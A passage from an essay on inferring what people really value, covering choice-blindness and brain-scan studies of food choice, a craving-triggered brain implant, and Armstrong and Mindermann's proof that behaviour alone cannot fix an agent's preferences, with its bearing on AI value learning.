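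The same check applies to Arpaly and Schroeder. Our approval of Huck's kindness may be our only reason for thinking it shows what he cares about most. To be consistent, they would have to apply the same standard to the man who believes in equality but feels drawn to discrimination. If his prejudice is deep and fits with much else in his character, we learn something about him from it that we couldn't learn from his sincere beliefs alone. Their theory can accept this, because integration depends on his psychology, not on whether his desires are good. Even an observer who dislikes the answer could look for evidence in what he notices, what he gives up for other people, and how he acts when he isn't thinking about his principles.

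### Giving reasons for the wrong choice

Huck could explain why he should turn Jim in but not why he shouldn't, and he trusted the side he could explain. People may do something similar with much smaller choices. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues had students choose one of five posters to take home (*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*). Two were reproductions of well-known paintings and three were humorous pictures with captions. Before choosing, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about something unrelated.

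About 5 percent of the students who had not analysed their reasons took a humorous poster, compared with about 36 percent of those who had. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people asked for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to describe, and it is easier to say what is funny about a caption than why one likes a Monet. The reasons temporarily change how people feel, but the original feeling returns once the poster is on the wall.

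An earlier study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had a similar result. Students who only rated five strawberry jams agreed fairly well with trained tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. The poster study is more relevant here because it used the students' own later opinions, and agreeing with experts does not prove that someone has picked the jam she will enjoy most.

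The poster study involved only a few dozen students and a choice that mattered little to them. In a similar 2006 experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden, people who were distracted by a puzzle before choosing a poster were later happier with it than people who had thought carefully. They were also happier than people who had chosen straight away, so the result doesn't clearly show that careful thought did harm. A large replication and meta-analysis by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no reliable evidence that distraction improves complex decisions in general. Wilson's own work suggests that analysing reasons disrupts people's attitudes mainly when they know little about the subject, so an art student might have kept her taste for Monet after explaining it.

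Students in the poster study gave reasons concerning the poster they went on to choose, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found in 2005 that people will also give reasons for a choice they never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

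Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including people who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Many people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, sometimes praising features, such as earrings, that their actual choice lacked. Their explanations were about as confident and detailed as those for their real choices. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

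The effect also occurs with flavours and moral opinions, where people perhaps have stronger preferences than they do between two unfamiliar faces, which may look alike and matter little to them. In a supermarket, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 shoppers to taste pairs of jams or teas, then secretly swapped their favourite for the other one. The shoppers detected no more than about a third of the swaps, although some pairs tasted very different. In 2012, the researchers gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When the participants discussed their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

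In a 2018 study of political opinions by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and their views then shifted towards the false ones and were still shifted a week later. This suggests that people who defend a swapped answer aren't just being polite or unwilling to admit a mistake, because then their real opinions should have stayed the same. The shift was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered answer. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment with 232 people.

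This is a problem for Keswani and colleagues' suggestion that we ask people for their reasons when their moral choices are unstable. If an interviewer asks Ruth why she wants quiet evenings, she may sincerely offer an explanation she has only just invented, and giving it will make her believe it more firmly next week.

Some kinds of questioning seem to do better. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but before some participants gave their reasons, a trained interviewer helped them recall the moment of choosing in detail, including where they had looked and what they had felt. These participants detected about 80 percent of the swaps, compared with about a third without this help. The study was small, and the interview may have improved people's memory of the face more than their understanding of why they chose it. But because the interviewer asked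 what had happened before asking why, participants had some chance of noticing feelings they had not yet put into words. Nobody asked Huck what he felt when Jim called him his best friend, and he left that feeling out when he argued with himself about what to do.

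## Snack choices predicted from brain scans: what a neural signal measures

People can describe their own motives badly. Huck left his affection for Jim out of his reasoning, and people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made. A brain scanner can record how someone responds to an option without asking for her reasons, or even for a choice. Researchers can now predict some choices from these recordings, but a correct prediction doesn't tell them whether the person would stand by the choice.

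### Predicting a choice before anyone offers it

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013), researchers scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of 100 snacks, and told them only afterwards that they would be choosing between the snacks. The researchers wanted to predict choices that are hard to observe, such as how much people would pay to protect a coastline. Hypothetical questions are a poor guide to such choices because people tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. Two of the researchers, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, had proposed the rule that counts only a person's consistent choices.

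The participants had eaten nothing for four hours. They saw each picture three times, for 2.75 seconds each, and knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end. After leaving the scanner, they chose between 50 pairs of snacks. Each snack appeared in only one pair, and the participants might have to eat something they had chosen.

The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells, in about 45,000 tiny cubes of grey matter. For each pair, the researchers took the response to one snack in every cube and subtracted the response to the other. Their model used these differences to calculate the probability, p, that the person would choose the first snack:

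p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ), where z = c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the difference in the first cube, w₁ is its weight in the model, and c is a constant. When z is 0, the model gives the first snack a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The chance is 73 percent when z is 1 and 88 percent when z is 2.

With so many cubes and so few choices, a model could easily fit all 50 choices by coincidence and then fail on new ones. The researchers therefore used a method that sets most of the weights to zero, and they tested each model only on choices not used to fit it. They fitted a model to 48 pairs, predicted the choices in the other two, and repeated this 25 times to cover all 50.

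The researchers began using each snack only once because of an early mistake. The first ten participants chose between 200 pairs in which the same snacks kept recurring, and the models predicted their choices correctly well over 80 percent of the time, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. Suppose someone chose crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins. A model that could only identify each snack from the scan could predict that she would choose crisps over raisins, without measuring how much she wanted any of them. The researchers left these ten people out of the individual predictions, along with eight others who had moved their heads too much, leaving 17 of the original 35.

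### Calibration

The researchers also checked whether the models were well calibrated, meaning as accurate as the probabilities they assigned implied. For example, if a well-calibrated model predicts ten choices with 90 percent confidence and another ten with 60 percent confidence, it should get about 9 + 6 = 15 of the 20 right, or 75 percent.

| Participants | Correct predictions | Expected from the models' confidence |
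|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Nine whose choices the models predicted better than chance | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| The other eight | 53.5% | 72.6% |

The models' predicted probabilities were equally high for both groups, but they roughly matched accuracy only for the nine. In that group, when the predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the share of correct predictions rose by about 8 points. For the other eight, predictions with higher probabilities were no more accurate. Smith and colleagues suggest that some of these eight people may not have paid attention to the pictures.

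A useful forecast needs both good calibration and what statisticians call resolution, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. Someone who gave every snack a 50 percent chance of being chosen would be perfectly calibrated but would tell us nothing about which snacks people will choose.

The 68.2 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked out these nine people after seeing how well the predictions had worked. Luck can't explain the whole result, since only about one person in 17 should pass such a test by chance. But we can't tell from the models' confidence whether the method will fail for a new participant. The researchers were better at predicting how much the group as a whole would value a snack, probably because some of the noise in individual scans averages out.

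### Forecasts and endorsements

Smith and colleagues say that an accurate forecast reveals a preference, by which they mean what a person would choose. They fitted their models to such choices. The participants were hungry and choosing something to eat that day, so even a perfect model would predict what hungry people choose for today. Many people in Amsterdam chose fruit for the following week but chocolate when the time came. A model fitted to the earlier choices would predict fruit and one fitted to the later choices would predict chocolate, but neither would show which choice the person endorsed.

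The models may not have been measuring desire. They became less accurate when limited to the two brain regions most closely associated with value. Activity in other regions seems to have helped because attention and arousal also tend to vary with value. These signals can help predict a choice, but they don't necessarily indicate desire. Someone may pay close attention to a chocolate bar because she wants it or because she has promised herself not to eat it.

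The study also did not test whether the scans predicted choices better than asking people beforehand would have. Participants rated how much they liked each snack only after choosing. The results therefore don't show that the scanner detected anything participants could not have reported.

### Dieters whose value signal ignores health

A value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how strongly a person tends to choose an option. In an influential 2009 study, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel looked for one in dieters. The participants rated 50 foods for taste and health, then chose between eating each one and eating a food they had rated as neutral. The researchers compared 19 people who usually turned down tasty but unhealthy foods with 18 who usually did not.

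The researchers found a value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the bottom of the frontal lobes, at the midline. The signal rose with the food's taste in both groups, but with its healthiness only in the group with more self-control. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper left side of the frontal lobes, was more active when people successfully controlled themselves. They concluded that this second region brings long-term goals such as health into the value signal.

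Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the study with 80 people in the Netherlands. They replicated the results for the value signal, including the difference between the two groups, but did not find strong support for the role of the dorsolateral region. They may have had too few people with good self-control to detect that role. Only six participants met the original definition of good self-control, so the researchers used a looser one, which 15 met.

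The two groups in the Dutch study gave almost identical ratings of how healthy the foods were, so misinformation does not explain why those with less self-control chose badly. They had also said that they were dieting to lose weight or keep it off. If we went by their value signals, we would conclude that they cared about taste and not about health. That might be true of some, who may not have meant what they said about dieting. Others may really have wanted to eat well and failed to act on it. The signal would look the same in both cases because it reflects what influenced the choice. *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making* describes it as reflecting a person's preferences "at the moment of decision", which for Ruth would be Tuesday evening, when she has the phone in her hand.

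### The effect of an instruction

Telling people what to think about just before they choose can also change what they choose. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (Tusche and Hutcherson, 2018), 36 people chose between foods under three instructions. They made the healthier choice 44 percent of the time when told to respond naturally, 42 percent when told to focus on taste, and 79 percent when told to focus on health.

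The researchers explained these choices with a model in which a person gradually accumulates evidence for or against a food until she has enough to decide. The direction in which the evidence tends to build up depends on a weighted sum:

Value = wₜ × tastiness + wₕ × healthiness

They estimated the weights from people's choices and response times. The last column of the table applies the average weights to a chocolate bar that scores +2 for taste and −2 for health.

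| Instruction | Weight on taste | Weight on health | Value of the chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 0.0163 | −0.0003 | +0.033 |
| Focus on health | 0.0044 | 0.0121 | −0.015 |

The average person would therefore tend to accept the bar when responding naturally and refuse it when thinking about health, even though her opinion of its taste and healthiness has not changed.

Tusche and Hutcherson expected that the instructions might also change the combined value signal in the ventromedial region, but found no such change. The region represented taste and health whatever people were focusing on. Activity changed to match the instructions mostly in the dorsolateral region. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2009 study, which compared different people rather than the same people under different instructions. But the result makes it harder to know where in the brain to look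 for someone's commitment to her diet.

The participants also decided whether to accept various ways of splitting money with a stranger. They made the generous choice 29 percent of the time when responding naturally, 50 percent when considering what was ethical, and 67 percent when considering the other person's feelings. The last two instructions both encourage reflection, but they led to different choices, as principle and sympathy did for Huck. People who responded more to the health instruction also tended to respond more to these two, even though the two tasks were on average more than a year apart, so the differences were not just noise.

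A researcher using brain scans to find out what people would endorse would have to choose one of these instructions. If she told them to respond naturally, their choices would still depend on whatever they happened to notice. To have them reflect instead, she would have to decide what they should reflect on, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Switching between options

Recordings from individual nerve cells can follow a decision much more closely than a scanner can, but they require electrodes inside the brain, so most of this work is on monkeys. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (Rich and Wallis, 2016), researchers recorded from an area just above the eyes while monkeys chose between two pictures that they had learned to associate with different rewards. The activity alternated rapidly between patterns associated with the value of each option. The way it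 switched predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

Switching of this kind may only show that a decision-maker is considering the options one at a time. If the brain of Sartre's student kept switching between his mother and the Free French, that wouldn't necessarily mean he had no settled preference. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, two macaques saw two gambles one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen. After each gamble disappeared, they often looked at the empty places where the gambles had been. Activity in the same area followed the value of the gamble that had appeared where they were looking. The longer they looked there, the more likely they were to choose that gamble.

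*Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, another study of two macaques, also found that the signal followed the value of the item the animal was attending to. Its authors speculate that the brain values items in turn and that other areas then compare them. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* found that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted monkeys' comparisons without changing the value they placed on each offer, which suggests that this area also helps compare values.

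The student's brain might therefore switch between the options whether he had a hidden preference, was indifferent or had no preference. Someone who knows she prefers tea might also switch briefly while reading a menu. A longer hesitation would show that the decision was difficult, but he could probably have told us that himself. His response to the neighbour's offer to bring his mother food would be better evidence of whether he was indifferent.

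### Wanting without liking

A signal can predict that an animal will pursue something without showing that the animal enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating wanting from liking, mostly in rats and mice. He measures liking by an animal's facial reactions. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react in similar ways. He measures wanting by how much the animal approaches, works for or eats the food.

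In 1989, many scientists thought that dopamine, a chemical in the brain, produced pleasure. That year, Berridge and colleagues reported on rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still showed the normal signs of liking sugar when the researchers put it in their mouths. Later work found that mice with unusually high levels of dopamine were more eager to get sweet food but showed no more signs of enjoying it. In another experiment, electrical stimulation made rats eat more, but their faces showed no more liking and sometimes showed more disgust.

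The human evidence is less direct. Some people who take certain dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively. This fits Berridge's theory but doesn't show how much they enjoy the gambling or shopping. If the theory applies to people, an addict's cravings could grow stronger while the drug gave him less and less pleasure. A model that predicted his choices from his brain activity would then mostly measure wanting.

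Measuring liking instead would not help. Lonnie doesn't want clear fluids and would find them distasteful, so he would score low for both wanting and liking, even though he would choose to drink them if he understood his condition. Someone caring for a dying parent may get little pleasure from it and still be certain she wants to do it. What Berridge calls wanting is a pull towards something, often triggered by a sight or smell. He distinguishes it from the more considered desires people form when they think about their goals.

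### Whether to keep one system and reject two

Perhaps different parts of the brain produce these different kinds of desire, and we could identify the right part. Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about AI safety, suggested something similar. People don't choose as they would if they were maximising a utility function. Muehlhauser explains this by proposing that three systems in the brain assign values to options and that all three influence what we choose. He took the three systems from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

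| System | How it values an action | How it might affect Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Works out the likely consequences and how good they would be | She leaves her phone downstairs so that she will sleep better |
| Model-free | Remembers how well the action has paid off before | She opens an app out of habit, although her friends have all left it |
| Pavlovian | Approaches or avoids certain things automatically | She turns towards the phone whenever it lights up |

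Most of the clearest examples involve animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese may keep pressing after someone has poisoned the cheese if it is relying on the model-free system, which stores the fact that pressing was worthwhile but not what pressing produced. In a 1986 experiment on the Pavlovian system, chicks kept running towards a bowl of food that retreated when they approached, although they could reach it only by walking away.

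Muehlhauser suggested that on reflection we might reject the model-free and Pavlovian systems as crude shortcuts and keep only the model-based one. If that system had consistent preferences, it would be much easier to work out a person's extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. Muehlhauser presented this as a first impression and said that nobody knew how the systems combined or whether the model-based one had anything like a utility function. He also considered keeping some mixture of the three. Yudkowsky said he would be suspicious of keeping only the model-based system, even though that sounded right and would make the task much easier. He imagined someone discarding the other two systems and then discovering that they had contained love and friendship.

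The suggestion works best for outdated habits. Ruth opened the app to hear from her friends, and now that they have left, she has no reason to open it. The model-free system has made something like a factual error, and we can correct it by appealing to a desire she still has.

But a planning system also needs goals. It can work out what would happen if Ruth left her phone downstairs, but it needs a source for the value of a good night's sleep. On Dayan's description, the values it uses depend partly on the person's current motivational state, so hunger or a craving can supply them. Frankfurt's wanton addict plans skilfully how to get his drug, so keeping only his model-based system might make him pursue it more efficiently.

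Some automatic reactions are also worth keeping. The sick feeling that stops Huck from reporting Jim is more like an automatic reaction than a plan, so this method might well count it as a crude shortcut. The wife in Scanlon's example would also object, since she wants her husband to think of her feelings without planning to.

The automatic systems may also be less crude than they sound. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, a squirt of disgustingly salty water would follow, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salty water while craving salt. Their automatic reaction had adjusted to the new need without any new experience of the reward.

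Even if neuroscientists could separate the three systems perfectly, they might still be unable to show that a person endorsed the model-based system without asking her. Finding that its values were the most consistent would not be enough, because an addict who planned every day around his drug could also be very consistent. Finding that it used the most information would not be enough either, because it could use that information to pursue any goal. Finding that following it led to more pleasure later would settle the matter only for someone who valued pleasure above everything else.

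Experiments that classify choices as impulsive don't avoid this problem. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* studied people who had to weigh immediate gains against long-term ones. When they wrongly accepted a tempting offer, activity related to its immediate value was stronger in one part of the brain, and activity related to its long-term value was weaker in another. The researchers could call these choices wrong because their task had a best strategy, but no one has defined a best strategy for Ruth's evenings.

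Smith and colleagues looked for brain activity that matched people's choices. A more promising method, possible in principle, would be to ask people for their considered judgements about many of their choices and look for activity that matched those judgements. We might find that activity in the model-based system usually did, and we could then use the signal to predict people's judgements about other choices. But the signal would be useful only because it matched people's judgements, and researchers would still have to decide when to ask for those judgements and how much to tell people first.

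### An implant that responds to craving

Doctors in the United States have used a brain signal in roughly this way to treat binge eating. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) describes two women, aged 45 and 56, who had severe obesity and often felt unable to stop eating. Both had regained most or all of the weight they had lost after gastric bypass surgery. They had also tried dieting, exercise, support groups and medication.

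Surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of the brain in the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in anticipating rewards. For about six months, the device only recorded brain activity. In one test, the researchers deliberately upset the women and then offered them a buffet of their favourite foods. Slow waves of activity grew stronger in the two seconds before a bite when the women felt they had lost control of their eating, but not before bites of an ordinary meal. At home, each woman kept a food diary and swiped a magnet over the device to mark each craving. The slow waves were stronger during these cravings than when she was just hungry, though for one woman this was clear on only one side of the brain.

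The researchers then programmed the device to deliver a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected the slow waves. The same method had earlier reduced binge-like eating in mice. After six months of stimulation, the changes were as follows:

| | Episodes of lost control | Weight | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | Down 80% | Down 5.9 kg (4.5%) | Still binge-eating disorder, but much less severe |
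| Second patient | Down 87% | Down 8.2 kg (5.8%) | No longer met the criteria |

Both women also said they felt more in control of what they ate. The researchers gave them no diet to follow and kept them blinded during stimulation to reduce placebo effects. But with only two patients and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the device. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the team had followed the women for another six months and had begun enrolling patients for a larger study.

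The signal was not specific to craving. Slow waves also occur during sleep, so the device stimulated only between seven in the morning and ten at night. When the researchers checked moments the device had flagged in the first patient, they found stronger slow waves in 74 percent of those from reported episodes, but also in 63 percent of those from ordinary waking recordings. For the second patient, the figures were 77 and 46 percent.

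Shivacharan and colleagues needed the women's own reports to connect the slow waves they recorded to unwanted eating at home. Before surgery, a psychiatrist talked with each woman about what losing control meant to her, and the women practised recognising and recording their episodes.

The device's purpose also came from the women, who had spent years trying to stop bingeing and agreed to brain surgery because other treatments had failed. Someone who loved rich food and had no wish to eat less might produce the same slow waves before a meal, as Frankfurt's willing addict might before taking his drug. Interrupting her cravings would go against both what she wanted and what she endorsed. A company could use the same signal to offer people snacks when they were least able to refuse.

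The women wanted to stop bingeing long before the surgery, so the device didn't cause that wish. Their satisfaction with the device is harder to interpret, because stimulating a region involved in reward might change how they feel about their eating or the treatment itself. To find out whether they still endorsed the treatment, doctors could switch the device off for a few weeks and ask whether they wanted it back on.

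## A dieter who eats cake: why behaviour does not fix preferences

The doctors who implanted the devices knew which eating to interrupt because the two women had told them. Someone who only watched the women eat would have had to guess. Suppose Martin swears off cake every morning and eats a slice every night. Four descriptions fit his behaviour equally well. Most people would say that he values his health and is weak-willed. The other three are stranger: he may value cake and choose well, he may value avoiding cake and always choose the worst option, or he may value nothing and act by fixed habit.

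### Rewards and planners

In inverse reinforcement learning, AI researchers try to infer what someone wants from what he does. They represent his values by a reward function, R, which gives a number to each action he could take in each situation. Values alone don't produce behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, p, which is the process that turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Together the two produce his policy, π, which specifies what he would do in every situation:

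p(R) = π

Any pair that produces Martin's policy fits his behaviour. For his evenings, the three strange descriptions look like this:

| Description | Reward for eating cake | Reward for skipping it | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values cake and chooses well | +1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Values avoiding cake and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
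| Values nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats cake at night, whatever the rewards |

His morning promises also fit all three descriptions. We can give promising a reward of +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and add it to his habits in the third. We can do the same for anything else he does.

The ordinary description is a little more complicated. Suppose the cake gives Martin 3 units of pleasure tonight and does 4 units of harm to his health later, and his present bias makes him count everything later at half its value. In the evening, eating is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = +1, so he eats. In the morning, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so eating is worth ½ × (3 − 4) = −½, and he promises to abstain.

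### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. Their proof, which they call trivial, pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. Martin could therefore value cake, health or collecting stamps and still eat cake every night. Watching him for longer can't help, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what he would do in every possible situation. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the choice of scale, which doesn't change how Martin ranks his options.

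The ambiguity matters when someone acts on a guess about Martin's values. Suppose a helper has to decide whether to keep cake in his kitchen. The decision is worth +1 to Martin if it suits his values and −1 if it doesn't, so a wrong guess leaves him 2 worse off than a right one. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1 whatever his values are, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

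The general result has the same form. A policy's loss is the best total reward available minus the total the policy can expect. Whatever policy a helper follows, under some reward function its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer under any reward function. Every reward function fits Martin's behaviour, so the helper can't rule that one out. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for AI systems whose reward signals might be corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to people. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a sensible guess about Martin would usually turn out so badly.

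### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face theories that fit the same evidence, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours Einstein's theory, but an engineer could use either because their predictions are identical. The choice matters more with preferences, because two descriptions of Martin can make identical predictions while one would lead a helper to buy cake and the other to throw it away. One reader of the post suggested that an AI might infer that people really want heroin, since they would pursue it after trying it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

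Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose we have the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits Martin. A program can run that planner on that reward function to get his policy, then produce the habit description by setting every reward to zero and adding a planner that always follows the policy. If the original pair took 1,000,000 symbols and these extra steps took 100, the habit description would need at most 1,000,100. A similar method gives short versions of the other two strange descriptions. Even if the best way to predict Martin is to calculate what a weak-willed man who values health would do, the habit description can include that calculation and treat the result as a habit.

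We can also reverse the ordinary description while adding very little complexity. We change the sign of every reward and have the planner change the signs back before it does anything else. In the reversed description, Martin wants to be ill and dislikes the taste of cake, but he plans as if he wanted the opposite, so he behaves exactly as before.

To prove both results, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that a short program can express steps such as changing a sign. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stood for the ordinary description and every other description was enormously long. Occam's razor would then give the answer we want, but only because we had built that answer into the language. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

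These proofs do not establish whether the ordinary description is longer than the empty ones or about the same length. If they are about the same length, Occam's razor gives no reason to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann think the ordinary description is longer, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer, but they support this only with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. A sensible account of a person must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as Savage and Allais did, and thousands of years of work on rationality have not produced a simple rule. In the conference's published reviews (2018), one reviewer thought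 an earlier version of this step needed more rigorous support, though Armstrong and Mindermann's reply seemed convincing. The reviewer also thought the argument about simplicity was the paper's main contribution, since Everitt's group had already proved the bound on losses.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. We could also count how long a program takes to run, but the habit description runs about as fast as the policy itself. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three strange descriptions. But someone could then explain half of Martin's behaviour as habit and the other half as perfect choice, and could divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

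### Modelling particular mistakes

One response is to specify the mistakes people make and account for them when inferring their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and time inconsistency. One example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still infer the wrong values.

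Their test cases involve people walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Alice heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, a closer branch would have saved her the walk. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. A computer model considers many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

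P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The first term on the right is how likely such a person would be to act this way, and the second is how likely we thought such a person was before seeing any actions. For Alice, the model infers either that her choices contain a lot of random error or that she likes the café only slightly more than doughnuts. If she had liked the café much more, she would have walked past the shop.

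In a third case, someone chose doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café. The model's estimate was close to the human result, but neither strongly favoured the café, and the judges may have been evenly split.

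This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Evans and colleagues consider only certain planners. Their setting for random error ranges from choosing completely at random to always choosing the best option. Negative settings would make people tend to choose the worst option. If the researchers allowed these too, and treated opposite tastes as equally likely beforehand, every explanation would have an equally probable opposite, such as one in which Alice hates the café but tends to choose what she likes least. They exclude such people in advance, as almost anyone would.

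Other researchers make different kinds of assumptions. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people's values have a rational structure, so we can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Martin wants to hike with his grandchildren at eighty, he probably values his health, even if none of his meals suggest it. This helps only if his values do fit together in this way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) accept that training an AI system on human feedback requires some model of how people express preferences. They test whether they can get people to express preferences in a way that better fits the model.

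### Asking about the mistakes

If we asked Martin, he would say that he regrets the cake. But formally his answer is another action, and we can pair any values with a planner that produces it. To use the answer as evidence of his values, we have to assume that what people say about their regrets is usually true. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, meaning one that distinguishes between pairs of values and planner that predict the same behaviour.

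*Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that his regret is accurate, he wants the sword. But he could still be someone who wants to lie about this and always fails. If we watch him over many rounds and he keeps trying to get swords, as he says he wants, the simplest remaining explanation is that he is rational. Occam's razor therefore becomes useful once we have assumed that his regret is accurate.

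Regret is not always a reliable guide to what someone prefers, however. A person talking to the relative who gave him an iPhone might not say how he really feels about it. Martin might express regret to please his doctor, or because he regrets everything he does. A helper whose only aim was to reduce regret could also succeed by persuading Martin to stop caring about his health.

Asking people which of their regrets are genuine may not settle the matter because, as Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, people can be as misleading about their own honesty as about anything else. If we ask someone else to judge, we depend on that person's biases. People can also be sincere but mistaken, as in the choice-blindness experiments, where they gave reasons for choices they had never made.

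In the same post, Armstrong asks why nearly everyone treats anchoring as a mistake. Suppose a buyer offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Now suppose he offers more because the seller has complimented him, either privately or on a live broadcast. Armstrong would call the response to the number a bias and the response to the broadcast compliment perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. The buyer offers more in all three cases, but we think people care about public praise and not about random numbers, and we don't get that judgement from watching him buy things.

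### Looking inside

Two people who act alike may still think differently, so we could look at how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice, who is playing against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other.

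If Alice were a computer program, we could try to learn her preferences by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. The code reveals her preferences only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance, and brain cells have no labels. Researchers who found activity in Martin's brain that rose when he saw cake would still have to decide whether it represented one of his values or an impulse, as with the dieters' value signals.

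Even for a very simple agent, complete knowledge of the mechanism may not settle what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an observer presses a third button, then switches to a second, and switches back if the observer presses again. We know its whole algorithm, so there is nothing more inside it to discover, yet we could say either that it always wants to press the button the observer has selected or that the observer keeps changing what it wants.

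Armstrong accepts that an agent's internal structure can provide much of the information needed to identify its preferences. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, he describes a short rule for reading an agent's code: find one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then count the first part as the agent's reward function. That reward function could be far more complicated than the rule used to find it. The rule would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't organised so neatly, so Armstrong wants a more complicated rule designed for people and a way to combine the preferences it finds.

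### How arbitrary the assumption is

Armstrong thinks normative assumptions help to define a person's values rather than being a way to discover them. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he imagines an AI that can predict people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong." One reader of his post on regret objected that he seemed to assume moral anti-realism, roughly the view that normative assumptions have no independent truths about value to match.

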